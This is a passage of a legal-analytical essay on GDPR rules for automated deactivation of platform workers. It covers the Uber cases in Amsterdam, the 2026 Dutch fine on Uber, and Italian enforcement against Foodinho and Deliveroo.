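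Uber had known since October 2020 that the case would depend on human review, so it had good reason to produce a convincing example if it had one. Its failure to do so is some evidence against its reviews of these accounts, though much less than an inspection would provide. Uber may have reviewed the accounts carefully but documented the work badly, or it may have withheld the details to protect its fraud detection.

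The judgment also gave the drivers less than its reputation suggests. BDK Advokati reads it as finding a breach of Article 22 as well as of the right of access, but it ordered Uber to explain its decisions, not to restore the drivers' accounts. The order to restore accounts came in the default judgment, which concerned other drivers. After a further dispute over the order to explain, the District Court ruled in October 2023 that Uber had not complied.

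Uber rejected the finding. In a statement that TaxiPoint reproduces, it said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which included meaningful human review. It said the lower court had acknowledged these processes. It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers from the UK, whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. One of the four drivers worked in Lisbon, but Uber is right that the rulings concerned few people. Its point about the lower court is weaker, because that court had relied on a description that nobody had contested.

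The findings on suspected fraud in the Dutch fine of 2026 concern temporary blocks, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL). The fine therefore does not settle how carefully Uber's staff reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud.

The appeal helps drivers mainly because a platform can no longer expect to win in Amsterdam just by describing its procedure. Drivers still have to sue, and this case took two and a half years. *Data Laws at Work (2025)*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that low-wage workers generally lack the resources and technical insight to know when a company is breaking data law, and that the Uber and Ola drivers could not turn their victories into systematic change. The lighter burden of proof does not help a driver who accepts a deactivation message as final. A data protection authority can examine how a platform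 handled thousands of accounts without waiting for drivers to sue.

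## Whether the person must come before the block: the 2026 Dutch fine on Uber

The drivers in the Amsterdam cases had sued over accounts that Uber closed permanently. In many other blocks, the software flags drivers and shuts them out first, and the company decides later what to do with them. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software take such steps alone and for telling drivers too little about it. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber has appealed.

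### How a French complaint reached the Dutch regulator

The case began when 171 Uber drivers in France turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to the French regulator, the CNIL. The CNIL says the complaint was filed in 2020 and supplemented in 2021. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, gives the year as 2019 in its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026).

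Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure, the regulator of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads a cross-border case. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the AP investigated, and the CNIL worked with it on the evidence and the draft decision. The AP fined both the Dutch company, Uber B.V., and its American parent. It had already fined Uber €600,000 in 2018, €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that Uber is still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines.

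The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection regulators cooperate. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, gives 2020 to 2022, but the Board's dates are safer. The AP accepts that Uber has since stopped.

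### What the AP found and what Uber disputes

The AP found three kinds of automated block. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, temporarily deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. According to the CNIL's notice, there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in all three.

That finding is simpler than the one the Court of Appeal made in 2023, when it had to judge whether the involvement of Uber's employees was more than token. If nobody took part, there is no reviewer whose competence or independence needs assessing, so the decision adds little to the test for a meaningful review. Its contribution concerns when the review should take place. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the blocks, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

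Uber's answer appears in most detail in a Reuters report by Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

| Type of block | The AP's finding | Uber's reply | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Software decided alone | The blocks were usually brief, and Uber closed no such account permanently without human review | Mostly law: whether a short block is serious enough for Article 22 |
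| Temporary, for low ratings | Software decided alone | Only a general reference to human reviews and appeals | Unclear |
| Permanent, for persistently low ratings | Software decided alone | Uber never automated permanent deactivation | Fact: whether a person decided |

Records could settle the dispute over permanent deactivation by showing whether an employee opened these drivers' files before their accounts closed. According to Gore-Langton, Uber says it "no longer" closes accounts permanently by software alone, which would concede that it once did. Sterling reports a flat denial, and his version is probably more accurate because his agency had the statement from Uber. If Uber can show that employees took part, the question becomes how well they reviewed the cases. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that the appeal will depend on this issue, specifically whether the system flags a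 case for a person or makes a recommendation that is in effect the decision.

Uber reportedly defends the fraud blocks on the ground that they were short, which is different from saying that a person ordered them. The two Amsterdam courts disagreed on whether a short block counts, which is a question of law. Uber would gain little by arguing that a block is not a "decision", because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had already read that word broadly in its advice on automated decisions by public bodies. Uber's better argument is that the blocks had too small an effect.

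How small the loss is depends on how long the block lasts. A driver who earns €2,500 in a month of 22 eight-hour days makes about €14 an hour, so a 40-minute block costs him less than €10 and a block of four working days costs him about €455. Blocks can be "usually brief" even if some are very long. If 95 out of 100 end within an hour and the other five last a week, five drivers lose a week's income. A court would need the whole distribution of durations, which Uber should be able to produce from its logs.

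As part of its defence, Uber said in a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that the company now offers human reviews, safeguards and appeals. The AP agrees that the violations have ended. But current safeguards do not show how Uber treated a driver in 2019, and PersonalData.IO maintains that drivers got no warning or chance to appeal.

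### How large the fine is

For breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform, the GDPR caps a fine at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year (or €20 million, if that is more). PPC Land gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion. The sum is then:

- Ceiling: 4% × €44.5 billion = €1.78 billion.
- Fine as a share of the ceiling: €824.99 million ÷ €1.78 billion = about 46%.
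- Fine as a share of turnover: about 1.85%.

The AP based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, although the conduct ended in 2022. Uber grew a good deal in between, so the same percentage of an earlier year's turnover would have produced a smaller fine.

Uber calls the amount disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected. It says that 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That count is too narrow to judge the fine by, so the result of dividing one by the other, about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading. The count covers only one of the five years of conduct being penalised and leaves out everyone whom the software blocked for suspected fraud. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers, which affected people whose accounts were never blocked. According to the AP's announcement of the 2023 fine, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy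 regulations*, about 120,000 drivers were working for Uber in Europe at the time of those earlier infringements.

Any figure for the fine per driver is guesswork because, as PPC Land notes, the AP has published neither a count of affected drivers nor a split of the fine between its two findings. TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'* states in its headline that Uber suspended 171 drivers, but that is the number who complained, all of them in France. Dividing the fine by 120,000 drivers would also be wrong, since most of them presumably never lost access.

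Uber still has a legitimate argument for a lower fine. The GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people a breach affected and how badly. If the fraud blocks were few and nearly all short, a court could uphold the findings and reduce the fine, but it would need the missing figures on how many blocks there were and how long they lasted.

According to the European Data Protection Board, there was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026. Large GDPR fines are often reduced or annulled on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced fines had been annulled or was under challenge, and a Luxembourg court sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. The money from Uber's fine would not go to the drivers. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action to seek compensation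 for them.

### Blocking first or reviewing first

The argument for blocking first is that a guilty driver can do harm during the review. Daring Fireball's *Dutch Regulator Fines Uber $1 Billion Suspending Dishonest Drivers* (2026), a post on a technology blog, reflects this view in its title. The title also treats the drivers' dishonesty as settled, although nobody has established which drivers are dishonest when they are blocked.

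As a rough illustration, suppose that a fraudster who stays active costs the platform and its passengers €30 an hour, and that an innocent driver loses €14 for each hour he is blocked. If half the flagged drivers are guilty, leaving them all active costs an average of €15 per driver per hour, while blocking them all costs €7. With these figures, blocking first costs less whenever more than about 32% of flagged drivers are guilty, a share that decent fraud software might well reach.

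But the €30 loss could be lower. Sterling's examples of suspected fraud are taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The platform can withhold payment for a suspicious detour and refund the passenger later, while the driver keeps working. If such measures cut the loss to €5 an hour, blocking first saves money overall only when at least about three-quarters of the flagged drivers are guilty. The calculation also gives a euro lost by Uber the same weight as a euro lost by a driver, who has less to fall back on and, if innocent, has done nothing to cause the loss.

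Both costs rise with every hour before someone reviews the case, so a fast review helps under either policy. If the platform blocks first, an innocent driver bears the cost of the delay and can do nothing to shorten it. If it reviews first, the platform bears that cost, and it also decides how many reviewers to hire. This seems to me a stronger reason for having a person review the case before the block than a comparison of total costs, which can favour either policy.

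Danger to passengers is different because a refund cannot undo an assault. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform should immediately stop the driver from taking more rides, even though the report may be false. The AP's published findings concern suspected fraud and low ratings, so they do not settle how a platform should handle such a report. An immediate block can also protect the driver from some fraud. If a stranger logs into Tomasz's account and tries to withdraw his earnings, Tomasz would want the software to block the account within seconds.

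Low ratings are the least urgent case, because an average moves slowly. If it covers a driver's last 500 ratings and stands at 4.6, five one-star ratings in one evening lower it by less than 0.04. The platform can see weeks ahead that a driver is approaching its limit, so it has plenty of time to have someone review the file. If one of those ratings comes with a complaint about dangerous driving, the urgency comes from the complaint rather than the rating.

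Uber's figure of 126 drivers makes it hard to argue that software had to decide alone because there were too many cases. If an employee had spent two hours on each driver, the work would have taken 252 hours in the year, or less than seven weeks of one person's time for the whole of Europe.

This matters because the contract exception in Article 22 covers only necessary automation. The AP found a breach, so it cannot have accepted that an exception covered these blocks, but neither the CNIL nor the European Data Protection Board gives the AP's reasons. The AP's position is harder to defend for fraud blocks, because some are urgent. The law may also change in Uber's favour. According to PPC Land, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let a company automate a decision even where a person could have taken it, which would defeat the argument from the 126 cases. By contrast, the 2024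 Platform Work Directive expressly requires a person to decide on suspensions.

### Why a later appeal does not make the first decision human

Under Article 22, the appeals Uber referred to do not make its decisions human, even if a person was involved at that later stage. If the chance to appeal were enough, a platform that offered appeals would never need any of the article's exceptions, and they would be pointless.

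A temporary block with serious consequences is a decision in its own right, even if a person reviews it later. A platform might reply that the block is only a step towards permanent closure, which a person decides. According to lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), the European guidelines say a decision is not solely automated if a person weighs other factors before the final decision. The platform's argument works if the block has no serious consequences, but Tomasz's income stopped at 23:40. If a reviewer clears him four days later, that is a second decision, and he has already lost four days' work because of the first. Back pay would compensate him for the first decision, but software would still have made it.

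Many drivers never reach the second decision. Suppose software wrongly blocks 100 drivers for a week each, 40 of them appeal, and the reviewers get every appeal right. The other 60 lose a week's income without a person considering their cases. A human decision before the block covers all 100, because it does not depend on drivers knowing that they can complain or being able to explain themselves in a foreign language.

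A later review cannot replace the human decision that should come before a block, but it is still useful because it can correct both human and automated decisions. The person who decides at midnight has little information and may get it wrong, and an appeal lets somebody else look again with the driver's evidence on file.

### What an urgent human check could look like

Human review before a block can be quick enough to keep a suspected fraudster from driving for days. In Tomasz's case, the software flags the three trips at 23:40. Instead of logging him out, it holds the payment for them and sends the case to an employee on night duty. It also sends Tomasz a question about the jump in his recorded route. He replies that he was in a tunnel, and the employee checks this on the map and clears him before midnight. If she had found a location-faking program on his phone, she could have blocked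 him just as quickly.

Her decision is narrower than the one on permanent closure. She has to judge whether the evidence justifies blocking this driver until somebody can investigate properly. She needs to see the trips and the driver's answer, and she needs the power to refuse the block. She also needs options between doing nothing and a full block, such as withholding one payment. If she does block him, she should write down why, and the block should have an end date.

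When a case can't wait even ten minutes, the software could pause the account by itself while it alerts the employee. A ten-minute pause probably has too small an effect to fall under Article 22, though no court has said so about this kind of pause. On a busy night, however, the pause could stretch to ten hours. To prevent this, the platform can have the pause end automatically unless a person extends it, with an exception for reports of violence. Innocent drivers would then keep their shifts even when the team is overloaded, though the platform would lose some money to fraud.

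A large company can afford the staffing. If a platform's software flags 50 of its 10,000 drivers a day and each case takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 12.5 hours a day. One person on duty around the clock could handle that, except at peaks. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes five or six full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If the software flagged 500 drivers a day, the same team would have less than three minutes for each, and the software would probably be making most of the decisions again. The platform would then have to hire more people or write better rules.

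## Whether the worker is told enough to contest the decision

A quick check by an employee on night duty helps Tomasz only if the platform tells him what to explain. The platform's message didn't mention a trip, so he had to guess which one it was about, and he guessed correctly. If he had thought the problem was an argument with a passenger on Tuesday, he would have sent a careful appeal about the wrong trip, and even a conscientious reviewer would have learned nothing from it about the tunnel.

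*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the right to contest a decision can become meaningless if the person lacks the relevant information. The paper also holds decision-makers responsible for the accuracy of the data they feed into an algorithm. A driver can explain that he lost GPS signal in a tunnel, but he can't point out that the company's file lacks half of his GPS points unless he has seen the file.

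### What a driver can ask for

Under Article 15 GDPR, Tomasz can ask the platform for a copy of his personal data, which should include the route with the gap in it. He has this right whether software or a person suspended him. If the decision was solely automated and had significant effects, the platform must also give him "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about such decisions in general terms even if no one asks.

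Lawyers long disagreed about how much the "logic" covers. As Metikoš recounts, Wachter and two co-authors argued in 2017 that a company need only explain how its system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision. Others replied that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. According to a 2021 commentary on the blog EU Law Analysis, many scholars, including its own authors, had expected the provisions to go unused, since hardly anyone had applied their 1995 predecessors.

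The Amsterdam Court of Appeal leaned towards the broader view in April 2023. It required Uber to disclose the factors behind the deactivations and roughly how much weight each carried, so that the drivers could understand the reasons.

The main authority is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a customer who was refused a €10 phone contract. The phone company had turned her down because of an assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, yet the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency had also told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency owed her a better explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, refused because it thought the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her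 nothing new.

She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

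The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person understands which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that the explanation is mainly meant to let people state their view and contest the decision under Article 22.

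A commentary titled *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory, partly because the ruling excludes in-depth technical information. That criticism is strongest where someone needs to check whether an explanation is true. Few drivers could use a formula, but a statistician working for their union could test it against real cases. The Austrian customer could point to an obvious contradiction, and the court said the agency would have to explain it if the Austrian judges confirmed it. A driver who receives a plausible but false explanation will rarely have such a contradiction to point to.

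### Uber's answer to the Court of Appeal

On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on whether Uber's explanations to its drivers were sufficient. It held that Uber had not complied with the Court of Appeal's order in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It found the explanation Uber gave a third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

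ADCU, the union behind the case, gives the fullest account of what was wrong with Uber's disclosure. It reports that Uber told the two drivers more about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated part. The court also rejected Uber's argument that the decisions had not been automated, a point Uber had already lost on appeal.

The penalty stood at €584,000 and was growing by €4,000 a day, so it had been running for 146 days, since about mid-May. The judge refused to suspend or cap it. She considered the failure serious and wrote, without making a finding, that Uber might be withholding information deliberately because it "does not want to give an insight into its business and revenue model".

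The judge thought the penalty high enough to make Uber comply. €584,000 is a great deal of money for two drivers. But a full year at €4,000 a day comes to €1.46 million, which a company of Uber's size could afford if it valued the secret highly. It is unclear whether Uber paid, appealed or eventually gave the two drivers a proper explanation.

### What a driver can do with a proper explanation

A rule about cancellations can show how an inadequate explanation differs from a sufficient one. Platforms commonly pay a driver a fee when a passenger cancels late or does not turn up. A dishonest driver can collect these fees by accepting rides and then avoiding the passengers. Suppose a platform tries to detect this with software that compares paid cancellations with completed rides. The software flags two drivers, Deniz and Marta, who each have 60 paid cancellations and 200 completed rides in one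 month.

The platform tells Deniz that its systems detected fraud and that two trained specialists confirmed it. He can deny the fraud, describe his good record and complain that nobody heard him. But he cannot dispute the figure of 60, because he does not know that anyone counted his cancellations. If a strike at the airport caused most of them, he has no reason to mention the strike.

Marta learns the rule, her two figures and the dates. She checks her own records and finds that 35 of the cancellations fell on three days when a strike grounded most flights and passengers never appeared. Without them, her ratio drops from 30% to 12.5%. A reviewer can confirm the strike in a minute. She might also find that the software counted some cancellations twice, or argue that the ratio alone does not prove that she avoided anybody.

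She still cannot make some arguments. She does not know whether 12.5% would have been low enough, because the platform has not told her the threshold. Without other drivers' data, she also cannot show that the rule flags airport drivers more often than others.

The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would solve the first problem. If the platform tells Marta that it would not have flagged her if she had had fewer than 40 paid cancellations, she knows she has to account for at least 21 of the 60.

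### Trade secrets and lessons for fraudsters

A dishonest driver could learn from the same sentence that 39 paid cancellations are safe. Uber and Ola raised this objection in Amsterdam. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers that advised the drivers' side, they argued that disclosure would help people get around their fraud checks. The companies also relied on trade secrets.

Dutch law allows a company to refuse access if this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. Metikoš explains that the Court of Appeal held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give a partial explanation and still keep their secrets. Eurofound overstates the ruling when it says that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to an explanation, because the court's reasoning assumes that a company may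 keep some details back.

The CJEU later ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot decide the outcome in advance, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

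This means the platform no longer has the final say, but it takes time. *Dun & Bradstreet* describes the balancing procedure as burdensome, which seems right for a suspended driver. He would first have to complain to a regulator or sue, and then wait while someone else studied information he could not see.

Most disputes would not need the procedure if platforms separated the facts of an accusation from the settings of the software. Platforms can safely give a driver the dates of the 35 cancellations he is accused of provoking, because a guilty driver already knows them and an innocent one needs them to contest the accusation. The exact threshold is more useful to a fraudster, but the damage is limited. If the fee is €5, a driver who stays below the threshold with 39 cancellations collects at most €195 for every 200 rides, and the platform can change the threshold from time to time or check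 some drivers below it.

Faked locations are a harder case because if a platform reveals which trace on the phone exposed a location-faking program, the program's makers can remove that trace. But the platform can tell the driver that it found such a program on his phone, and on which date, without revealing how. He can then reply that he had sold the phone by then, or that someone else was using his account.

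The argument that explanations help fraudsters evade detection also weakens over time. Most of the rules in Mastermind, Uber's earlier fraud engine, lasted only a few weeks, and by October 2023 the drivers in the Amsterdam case had been without their accounts for three years or more. Unless Uber was still using the same rules, an explanation would have taught fraudsters very little. Uber writes on its website that all companies, itself included, should do better at explaining how their technology works.

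### Getting the information in time

A driver who believes that a person made a decision will not ask for human intervention. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber for failing to inform drivers, who, IO+ reports, could not contest decisions that they did not know software had made. In the earlier case that led to the €10 million fine of 2023, the regulator found that Uber had made it unnecessarily difficult for drivers to request access to their data, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines.

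Organisations with money and patience have obtained more information through Article 15 than individual drivers have. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the foundation's 2026 class action against Uber, brought on behalf of drivers in seven countries over automated pay and ride allocation. The foundation used access requests to collect data on actual trips and gave the data to the economic consultancy Oxera. In a preliminary analysis, Oxera estimates that the automated system lowered hourly earnings for 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. For the UK, the figures are 66.7% and £5,337.

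These figures come from a claimant, and the drivers whose data the foundation obtained may not be typical. But no driver could have produced such an estimate from their own file, which shows only what they earned, not what they would have earned under another system. Pooled access requests can therefore help outsiders oversee the system, even when the platform publishes nothing.

Access requests do little for someone whose account is blocked today. The GDPR gives a company a month to answer one, and two more if the request is complex, but Tomasz received the final answer to his appeal after four days. Unless the suspension message states the platform's reasons, he has to defend himself before he can find out what he is supposed to have done. To address this, the 2024 directive requires platforms to give workers written reasons for the most serious decisions. Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company,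 had been sending its riders standard messages.

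## What inspectors found at Deliveroo and Foodinho in Italy

Sebastian Galassi, a rider in Florence, died after a road accident on 1 October 2022, during a delivery for Foodinho. On 3 October, Foodinho's software sent a standard message to his account. According to the message, the company had deactivated the account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. His family made the message public, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation.

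The Garante had already fined Foodinho in June 2021 and Deliveroo's Italian company six weeks later. A unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, then inspected Foodinho's offices in December 2022 and in February and March 2023. A further inspection followed in July, after a report about the company's handling of riders' data. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reports that the inspectors watched employees log in to the Glovo platform, exported records of deactivations and obtained part of an internal chat. The Amsterdam judges had no such access to Uber's systems and relied on what four drivers and the company told them.

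All three Italian fines cover a breach of Article 22(3) along with many other violations. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* lists unclear privacy notices, long storage of data and weak access controls in 2021, and the 2024 decision adds facial recognition without a legal basis. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) followed an investigation that, according to the law firm Hunton, concerned about 8,000 riders. Deliveroo had collected too much data on them and had not properly explained the algorithm that managed their shifts. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists Article 22(3) among the provisions Deliveroo breached, and JD Supra, a legal news site, reports the orders that came with the fine.

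| | Foodinho, June 2021 | Deliveroo, July 2021 | Foodinho, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 18,684 registered at the 2019 inspection | About 8,000 | 36,545 active in 2022 |
| Automated systems | Excellence score; order allocation (Jarvis) | Performance rating; shift booking; order allocation | Excellence score; order allocation; account blocks; some deactivations |
| Breach of Article 22(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
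| Main orders on automation | Offer human intervention and a way to contest decisions; check the algorithms regularly | Explain the algorithms; check their accuracy periodically | As in 2021, with trained staff who can disregard the software's output |
| Fine | €2.6 million | €2.5 million | €5 million |

### How a score decides who gets to work

Foodinho's riders booked their work in advance, in slots of one hour. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) records how the booking system worked when inspectors visited in July 2019:

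1. Foodinho estimated how many riders it would need in each slot, using past orders and the share of riders who had stayed away or refused orders. It opened that number of places.
2. The software gave each rider an "excellence score" for their last 50 deliveries.
3. Riders with high scores saw the calendar before the others and chose first.
4. Foodinho offered the remaining places in a second round, in which the score did not count.
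5. During the slot, the Jarvis system offered each order to a rider, usually the one nearest to the pick-up point.

In 2019, productivity and work during busy hours each made up 35% of the score. Customers' ratings counted for 15%, the number of deliveries for 10%, and ratings from restaurants and shops for 5%.

By 2023 Foodinho had changed the formula. The software now used data from the rider's last 28 days on the platform and gave recent days more weight. The components' weights differed between cities. In Florence, deliveries counted for 45%, customers' ratings for 33%, work in high-demand slots for 17% and turning up for booked slots for 5%. The high-demand slots totalled only six hours a week, generally at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday.

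Suppose Giulia delivers in Florence on weekdays and looks after her children at weekends. On a scale from 0 to 5, she gets 3 for deliveries, 4 for customers' ratings, 5 for turning up and 0 for high-demand slots. Leaving aside the extra weight for recent days, her score is 0.45 × 3 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.17 × 0 = 2.92. If she moved some of her hours to the weekend and got full marks for high-demand slots, her score would rise to 3.77, even with the same number of deliveries.

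The software also rescaled scores within each city. In Foodinho's example, if the lowest score in a city is 4 and the highest is 5, the software stretches that range to run from 0 to 5, so a rider with 4.2 ends up with 1. Giulia's score could therefore fall because other riders had improved, and a reviewer who looked only at her file would find no reason for the drop.

Foodinho argued that riders were free to decide when to work, and that the score only set an order of priority when too many of them wanted the same slot. The inspectors obtained figures on how full each slot was and found that some slots in Rome and Milan were full every day. Foodinho also assumed a shortage of slots when it explained its penalty for missed slots, saying that an absent rider harmed others who could have booked the place. The Garante concluded that a low score reduced riders' opportunities to work.

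Deliveroo also rated riders' performance automatically and used their data to assign work, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection supervisory authority fines two food delivery companies* (2021). A court in Bologna had already ruled on 31 December 2020 that Deliveroo's system for booking shifts was discriminatory. Nardocci (2021) describes the ruling as the first time a national judge had condemned the platform's booking system as discriminatory. The system ranked riders without accounting for why they had missed a shift, so missing one because of illness or a strike counted the same as missing one without a reason.

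Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* links the Bologna ruling to the Garante's first Foodinho order, which required the company to check its algorithms for discrimination. In November 2023 a labour court in Palermo found three of the four components of Foodinho's score discriminatory: deliveries, high-demand hours and missed slots. It ordered a plan to remove their discriminatory effects.

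Both courts could condemn the rules themselves without finding out whether anyone had reviewed a particular rider's score.

### The missing safeguards

Foodinho could rely on the contract exception, so no person had to approve every score or order. Under the exception, riders must still be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. In 2021 the Garante found that Foodinho lacked these safeguards.

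Foodinho argued that people took part in the decisions because they set the parameters of the score. But choosing a weight of 35% for busy hours does not involve looking at any rider's work. Foodinho also pointed out that riders could reach customer service by chat, by email or at a desk. This was a better argument, since an employee who could correct a score after hearing from the rider would provide human intervention.

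The second investigation found that riders could do little with that contact. They could see how many good and bad ratings they had received, but could not link a rating to a customer or an order, so they could only make a general complaint. If a customer marked Giulia down because the restaurant had packed the wrong dish, she could not explain the mistake without knowing which delivery the rating was for. Foodinho did not tell the Garante how staff handled such complaints or what the outcomes were. Customers' ratings were only one of the four components.

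Foodinho submitted an expert report to show that people supervised the score. The report found 198 manual interventions across Italy in seven days, which the Garante considered far too few for a company with thousands of riders. The bigger problem is that Foodinho relied particularly on cases in which staff had added places to a slot. Adding a place helps whoever books it, but it doesn't involve reviewing any rider's score.

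In June 2023, a Palermo labour court held that Foodinho had not proved that people were involved. The court added that, even on Foodinho's own account, people would only have entered data or started the system, and the software still made the final decision.

Foodinho gave riders little reason to ask for human review. It told them in its privacy notice that it created no profiles and took no automated decisions. In its terms and conditions, it reserved the right to disable an account "for any reason or no reason", but it told inspectors that it did so only on specific grounds and that riders could get their accounts restored.

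### How Foodinho blocked and deactivated accounts

Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022 and blocked 53,861, or about one and a half blocks for every active rider, although some riders probably had several and others none. The software imposed blocks automatically for six reasons, including an expired document, missing training and the amount of cash a rider was holding. An employee then checked what the rider had sent in and could restore the account.

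Before deactivating an account, Foodinho emailed the rider about suspected fraud or another problem, suspended the account and allowed six days for a reply. If the rider replied, the operations team considered the explanation and restored or closed the account. If the rider did not reply, Foodinho sent a termination letter. In principle, this was better than the process the Uber drivers in Amsterdam had described, because riders could respond before the final decision, though they could not work while they waited.

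However, the software also sent every rider whose status changed the standard message that Galassi's account had received. It presented the deactivation as final and mentioned the last invoice, but included nothing about how to get the account back. A rider who believed it might not reply within the six days, and Foodinho would then close the account for that reason.

In Galassi's case, a person made the decision. Foodinho's managers learned of the accident from a news report on 2 October. At 9:01 the next morning, the operations manager told an employee to disable Galassi's account, as they had done in other cases. The company said this was to stop anyone else from using it. The system had no option for a rider's death, so the employee chose "other", and the software then sent its usual message.

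Foodinho called the message a human error and argued that the GDPR does not protect the dead. The Garante rejected both arguments because the message resulted from how the company had set up the system, and Italian law lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights. The employee had a sensible reason for the decision, but the system could not communicate it.

For ordinary deactivations, Foodinho maintained that employees always made the decision. Its expert report argued that the workload was low enough for people to have handled it. The inspectors compared the report with the company's data and found three weaknesses:

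- The experts had counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The inspectors' figure for the whole year works out at 17 a day, on top of about 148 blocks.
- The experts had searched only for records that contained an operator's email address. If the software had deactivated an account by itself, their search would not have found it.
- In a separate analysis of document checks for new riders, the experts had used average speeds. The detailed data contained peaks well above the speed that the experts themselves considered possible for a person.

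The first weakness matters least, since a few employees could handle 17 deactivations a day with care. The second is serious because the experts were testing whether people carried out the deactivations, but their search excluded the cases that could have shown otherwise. The inspectors could see this exclusion because they had the database query, whereas a judge who received only the finished report might well have accepted it.

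The exported records also showed that Foodinho's operators had recorded ratings and reassignments as reasons for deactivating riders. The company had said that it did not use these reasons in Italy, although "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" both appeared in its systems. A reassignment means that a rider refuses an order or gives it back, and Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders for refusing work. Riders who had received only the standard message could hardly have proved that they were removed for refusing work.

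In many cases the person who deactivated the account worked for an outside call centre. Foodinho had told the inspectors that these call centres only helped new riders register and answered questions during deliveries. The Garante found no evidence that anyone had instructed call-centre staff on deactivations before February 2024. An operator's name in the record therefore proves little about the quality of the decision, because a call-centre worker without instructions would struggle to know when to refuse a deactivation.

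Foodinho's Spanish parent company owns the software, and Foodinho's own employees did not fully understand it either. In July 2023 the inspectors found that every Italian rider had a "rating", separate from the excellence score, which the company could not at first explain. The rating was left over from an older version of the app, which gave everyone 4.5. It did no apparent harm, but reviewers cannot judge whether to disregard a rating if they do not know what it means.

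Foodinho used facial recognition to check that the registered rider was the one working, and riders who failed the check could not book new slots. In July 2022 the company suspended the system because a bug closed the app during the check and the software recorded this as a failed attempt. Foodinho said this could have led to unjustified blocks. It began testing the system again in February 2023 and later restored it throughout Italy. The Garante banned it in 2024.

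The Garante held that the software alone imposed the blocks, and that for some grounds of deactivation Foodinho had not shown any meaningful human contribution. It did not find that nobody reviewed deactivations. One of these grounds was the use of a bot, which Foodinho inferred when an account booked slots on different days within a second. The Garante thought that such grounds left a person nothing to verify, which goes a little far, because a reviewer could still check whether a fault in the app had produced the bookings. But Foodinho had to show that someone did so, and it had only asserted that staff carried out a "manual check".

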